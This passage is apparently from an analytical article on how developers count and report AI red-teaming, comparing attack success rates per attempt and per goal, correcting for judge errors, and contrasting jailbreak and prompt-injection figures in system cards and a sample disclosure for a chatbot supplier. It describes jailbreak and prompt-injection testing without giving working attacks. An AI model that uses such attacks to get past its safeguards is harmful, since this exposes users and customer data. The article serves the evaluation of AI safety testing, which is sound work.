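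The fixed suite's figures also depend on repetition. Suppose its 20 failures came from only four of the 500 messages, each of which drew a bad reply five times out of 40. Then 0.1 per cent of replies were failures, but 0.8 per cent of messages produced at least one. If the supplier had sent each message only once, it would have had about a 59 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Repeating the messages was therefore useful, but the supplier still tried only 500 different ones, which readers could not tell from a report of 20,000 attempts.

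### When the judge makes mistakes

Two developers could agree on what an attempt is and still get misleading rates, because a judge may make more mistakes with one system than with another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a formula for the success rate that a tester should expect to see:

expected ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true share of attacks that succeed. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge labels as successes.

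The researchers imagine two equally safe systems on which half of all attacks really succeed. The judge classifies 80 per cent of the replies from each system correctly, but its mix of errors differs between them. As a result, the expected success rate is 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. This would happen if the judge correctly flagged 76 per cent of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the failed ones, compared with 90 and 30 per cent on the second. A buyer comparing the two rates would choose the first system, even though the judge's errors account for the whole difference.

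Something like this seems to happen in practice. The researchers cite a study in which the same attack succeeded 24 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a simple rule judged the replies. When a language model judged them, the attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet, so Haiku now appeared more vulnerable than Sonnet.

Judge errors distort results most when failures are rare. If the supplier's judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, a chatbot that never gave anything away would show about 20 failures in 20,000 messages, the same number the fixed suite found. The same error rate would add only about ten false successes to the automated attack's 500.

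A tester who has measured the judge's mistakes can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

*α* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge recognised 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of failed attacks, the automated attack's 5 per cent success rate would correspond to a true rate of about 3.4 per cent. To measure the judge's error rates, somebody has to read a sample of both the replies it flagged and those it didn't.

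Poorly chosen prompts make a test misleading even if the judge is perfect. One of the 160 prompts that the Microsoft researchers reused asked how adult websites' subscriptions work. Of the ten prompts about political activity, they thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were plainly acceptable. Prompts like these make a model look more dangerous than it is. The supplier could also make a model look safer than it is by filling its suite with crude requests that any chatbot would refuse.

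### The units in system cards

Developers' published figures show these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several kinds of test separately. Under "Static Jailbreak Evaluations", it gives refusal rates on a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote. In the part on adaptive attackers, it counts Astra as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if the model resists all *n*.

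The labels are looser elsewhere in the card. Under "Automated Red-teaming for Jailbreaks", OpenAI includes replays of known jailbreaks as well as searches for new ones, which fits the broad view. It estimates that one part of this work used 200,000 A100e GPU-hours, a measure of computing based on a particular type of chip. The estimate covers only running the model under attack, not the attacking models and their helpers. Four private firms also tried to find jailbreaks, using people and automated methods together. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours they spent or how many attempts they made. It says they found no jailbreaks that met its criteria, which required an attack to unlock prohibited behaviour without making the model much worse at the task. The firms may therefore still have got some bad answers.

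Anthropic has measured testing of Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, in other units. The system card describes internal and external red teaming of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to SC Media, a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find faults, involved about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours. It produced two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks and no *universal jailbreak*, one that works on many different prohibited requests without a redesign. Quartz (2026) reports that governments and other outside testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 before launch and also found no universal jailbreak.

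Google disclosed less about Gemini 3 in late 2025. VentureBeat found that the model card described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates for different kinds of attack or for repeated attempts. For example, halving the failure rate could mean reducing it from 40 per cent to 20 per cent, or from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

| Test | Effort reported | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
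| GPT-6 Astra, part of the automated red teaming (OpenAI) | 200,000 GPU-hours | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed |
| GPT-6 Astra, private firms (OpenAI) | Four firms | No jailbreak that met the criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark (OpenAI) | 1,810 chosen attacks, 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% success |
| Fable 5, bug bounty (SC Media) | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for particular tasks |
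| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, outside testers (Quartz) | Thousands of hours | No universal jailbreak |

These efforts cannot be ranked by size. An hour of computing does not equal a fixed number of hours of human work, and OpenAI points out that more efficient attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing. A developer using an inefficient attack could therefore report more GPU-hours than a developer who ran a better test.

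The number of attempts also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Fable 5 bounty averaged about 100 attempts an hour, or one every 36 seconds, whereas the supplier's testers held one and a half conversations an hour. Either many bounty participants used programs, or each message counted as an attempt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a separate study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 goals with hundreds of thousands of attempts. A summary could give either figure as the study's size, although there were at least 25 times as many attempts as goals.

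Hours of human testing are easier to compare, at least as a measure of labour. VentureBeat reports that over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours on the original GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. That is more work than the 1,000 hours in the Fable 5 bounty, but the two groups of testers may have differed in skill and in how much of the system they could see, so the longer test wasn't necessarily better. The GPT-5 testers averaged roughly 12 hours each, so many probably had little time to study the system.

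The results differ even more than the efforts, because a universal jailbreak is much harder to find than a single failure. The supplier's testers found 120 failures, but if each trick worked on only one kind of request, the supplier could still announce that 800 hours of expert testing had found no universal jailbreak.

Attack success rates can be compared when testers run the same attacks with the same number of attempts and the same judge. On the Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI reports a success rate of 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra resisted these attacks better. SC Media reports rates of 5.4 per cent for Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent for Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's internal automated tests, though Anthropic cautions that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real use.

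Different developers' scores can be compared only if their models faced the same attacks with similar safeguards switched on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent against Anthropic's Opus 5 after 15 attempts, also in a Gray Swan test. That is well below Astra's 8.5 per cent, but Gray Swan has collected attacks in several rounds, so the two models may not have faced the same ones. Readers could check this more easily if each developer also published a score for the other's model.

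Two rates for a single model can differ just as much. When OpenAI's own GPT-Red attacked Astra with indirect prompt injections, OpenAI recorded that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of the time, counted by query, which is a failure rate of 0.21 per cent. The failure rate in the Gray Swan test of the same kind of attack was 8.5 per cent. The two tests used different attacks and different units, and neither gives an overall rate at which Astra fails against prompt injection.

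Comparisons with older models can mislead too. On OpenAI's static prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 per cent of the time and Astra 97.3 per cent. OpenAI notes that attacking models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. The figures show that Astra resists those attacks, but they probably exaggerate how much safer it is against attacks designed for Astra. Similarly, a VentureBeat table compares an attack success rate of 4.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 with 89 per cent for GPT-5, but the GPT-5 figure dates from before OpenAI patched the model.

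### Who gains from each way of counting

A developer has reason to prefer the broad view because it can report more testing and a lower failure rate, and the extra tests cost little to run. If a customer or regulator asks only whether somebody red teamed the system, the developer can say yes after running a downloaded list of prompts.

Under the broad view, hiring better testers can also make a chatbot seem less safe, because they will usually find more failures and readers may judge the chatbot by its overall failure rate. The supplier could report a lower rate by cutting the 800 hours and running the fixed suite more often.

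Under a narrow definition, where only people can red team, the supplier can publish the 120 failures its testers found and leave the automated attack's 500 out of the red-teaming report. It can also pay for more hours of testing instead of more skilled testers. In their review of six red-teaming exercises, Feffer and Sinha found that testers with limited time sometimes returned to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Crowdworkers in these exercises typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. A supplier could report many hours and failures from such testing even if the harder risks went untested.

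Outside testers have interests as well. Firms that sell human experts benefit if buyers think only people can red team, while software vendors benefit if automated tests count. Researchers promoting an attack will prefer a success rate counted by goals, such as Cisco's 100 per cent for DeepSeek R1, and a company selling a defence will prefer one counted by attempts, though both figures may be accurate.

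Some reports avoid the choice by mentioning red teaming near a number that measures something else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions in its introduction "targeted red-teaming" for cybersecurity and biology, and then feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. A hurried reader could mistake these partners for the red team, but they are customers or collaborators who tried the model. In a post about Astra's release, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, and soon afterwards describes its "internal and external red-teaming". That figure matches the result for the fixed set of prompts in the system card. Nothing in the post is false, but the reader has to consult the card to learn which kind of test produced the figure.

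Section headings can cause the same confusion. Anthropic used the heading "External Agent Red Teaming benchmark for tool use" in one system card and just "External Red Teaming" in the matching place in another. If the tests were similar, the shorter heading left out "benchmark", the word that would have told readers most about them.

Feffer and Sinha had this vagueness in mind when they alleged "security theater" in 2024. Their complaint is broader than the Giskard developer's objection to selling scans as red teaming. They argue that the public discussion of red teaming did more to reassure regulators than to solve particular problems. They accept that companies may test effectively in private, but outsiders cannot tell such a company from one that has only used the term.

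### What developers should have to report

Feffer and Sinha propose a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, organisers should state which version of the system they will test, its existing safeguards, the chosen threat model and what would count as success. During the exercise, they should record who the testers are, what the testers may do, how much time and computing the testers have, and whether those resources match a real attacker's. Afterwards, they should set out the findings, the cost, who may read the full report, and how they will check that any fixes work.

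Answers to these questions would reveal much of what a single total leaves out. The supplier would have to name its automated tools, explain why it used them, and say who did the 800 hours of work. However, the bank treats automated tools as aids to a human team. It doesn't require separate totals for people and programs, or a statement of whether a success rate counts attempts or goals. The supplier could answer most of the questions fully and still publish the 2.1 per cent figure.

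The review also helps explain why voluntary disclosure may fall short. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not the cost of experts or language models, and none gave the full cost. Feffer and Sinha recognise that publishing successful attacks could help real attackers. Publishing costs is much less risky, and so is listing the areas that nobody tested. Such a list is probably more useful to a customer than another hundred examples.

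*Comparison requires valid measurement* recommends that testers define what they are measuring, including the attacker's goals and resources, and compare only rates that measure the same thing. Testers should also check that an answer to each prompt would be harmful, publish the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack, and correct the rates if the errors differ much.

This would stop the supplier from comparing its automated attack's 80 per cent with a competitor's 5 per cent unless both had counted goals and allowed 200 attempts at each. The supplier could still explore without measuring. The researchers accept that red teaming often serves to show that a failure is possible, or to find unexpected problems, and that such work need not produce a rate. The tester who discovered that the chatbot would reveal the engineers' schedule had found something important, even though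 one failure in one conversation is useless as a statistic.

They also found that many papers define the attack success rate ambiguously, and that readers often cannot correct a bad comparison because nobody kept detailed records. The supplier could avoid this by logging every attempt, its goal and the judge's decision, and by publishing the counts for each goal. Another company could then calculate the rate per attempt or per goal, and see whether most successes came from a few easy goals. The supplier wouldn't need to publish the messages themselves.

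Better counts won't help much if the developer has chosen the wrong harms to count. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) cite criticisms that developers' own red teams rely too much on the developer's categories of harm and lack variety in their members, and they propose public exercises run with governments. In one pilot, open to any adult living in the United States, participants tried to make three language models give harmful food advice, plan impossible trips or reveal the endings of films. This may well bring in people a company would never have hired. But it doesn't solve the problem of units, because Kennedy and colleagues give the exercise's size as 457 people enrolled, which doesn't show how long people tested or how many attempts they made.

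OpenAI's Astra card shows that a developer can already separate static tests, adaptive attacks and outside testing in one document. It also gives success rates for one, ten and 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, a breakdown VentureBeat had not found for the earlier GPT-5.2. But the four private firms combined human and automated work, so their testing would not fit neatly into either category. A developer should report such mixed work separately and explain what the people decided, instead of assigning it to whichever category looks better.

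### A disclosure for the supplier

The supplier doesn't have to settle the definition of red teaming to give an honest account of its tests. It could publish something like this, with a file of results for each goal:

> We tested the chatbot with its filters on, before repairing the faults described here. We assumed an attacker who has no account and uses the public chat window. We counted a reply as a failure if it gave account data to someone who had not proved the account was theirs. Our human testers could also report any other reply that might help someone harm a customer.

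| | People | Automated attack | Fixed suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1,200 conversations over 800 hours | 10,000 attempts: 200 at each of 50 goals | 20,000 messages: 500 different ones, each sent 40 times |
| Did later messages depend on earlier replies? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who chose the aims? | The testers, who could change them | Our staff, before the test | Our staff, before the test |
| Failures | 120 conversations (10%) | 500 attempts (5%); 40 goals (80%) | 20 replies (0.1%); 4 messages (0.8%) |
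| Who judged the replies? | Staff with access to the customer database | A program; staff confirmed all 500 successes | A program; staff confirmed all 20 failures |

> Our staff also read 1,000 randomly chosen replies from the automated attack that the program had passed, and found two failures it had missed. This suggests it missed about 19 among the 9,500 attempts it marked as unsuccessful. They read another 1,000 from the fixed suite and found none. We did not test an attacker with an employee's access, or conversations in any language other than English. We give no combined failure rate because conversations, attempts and repeated messages are different things.
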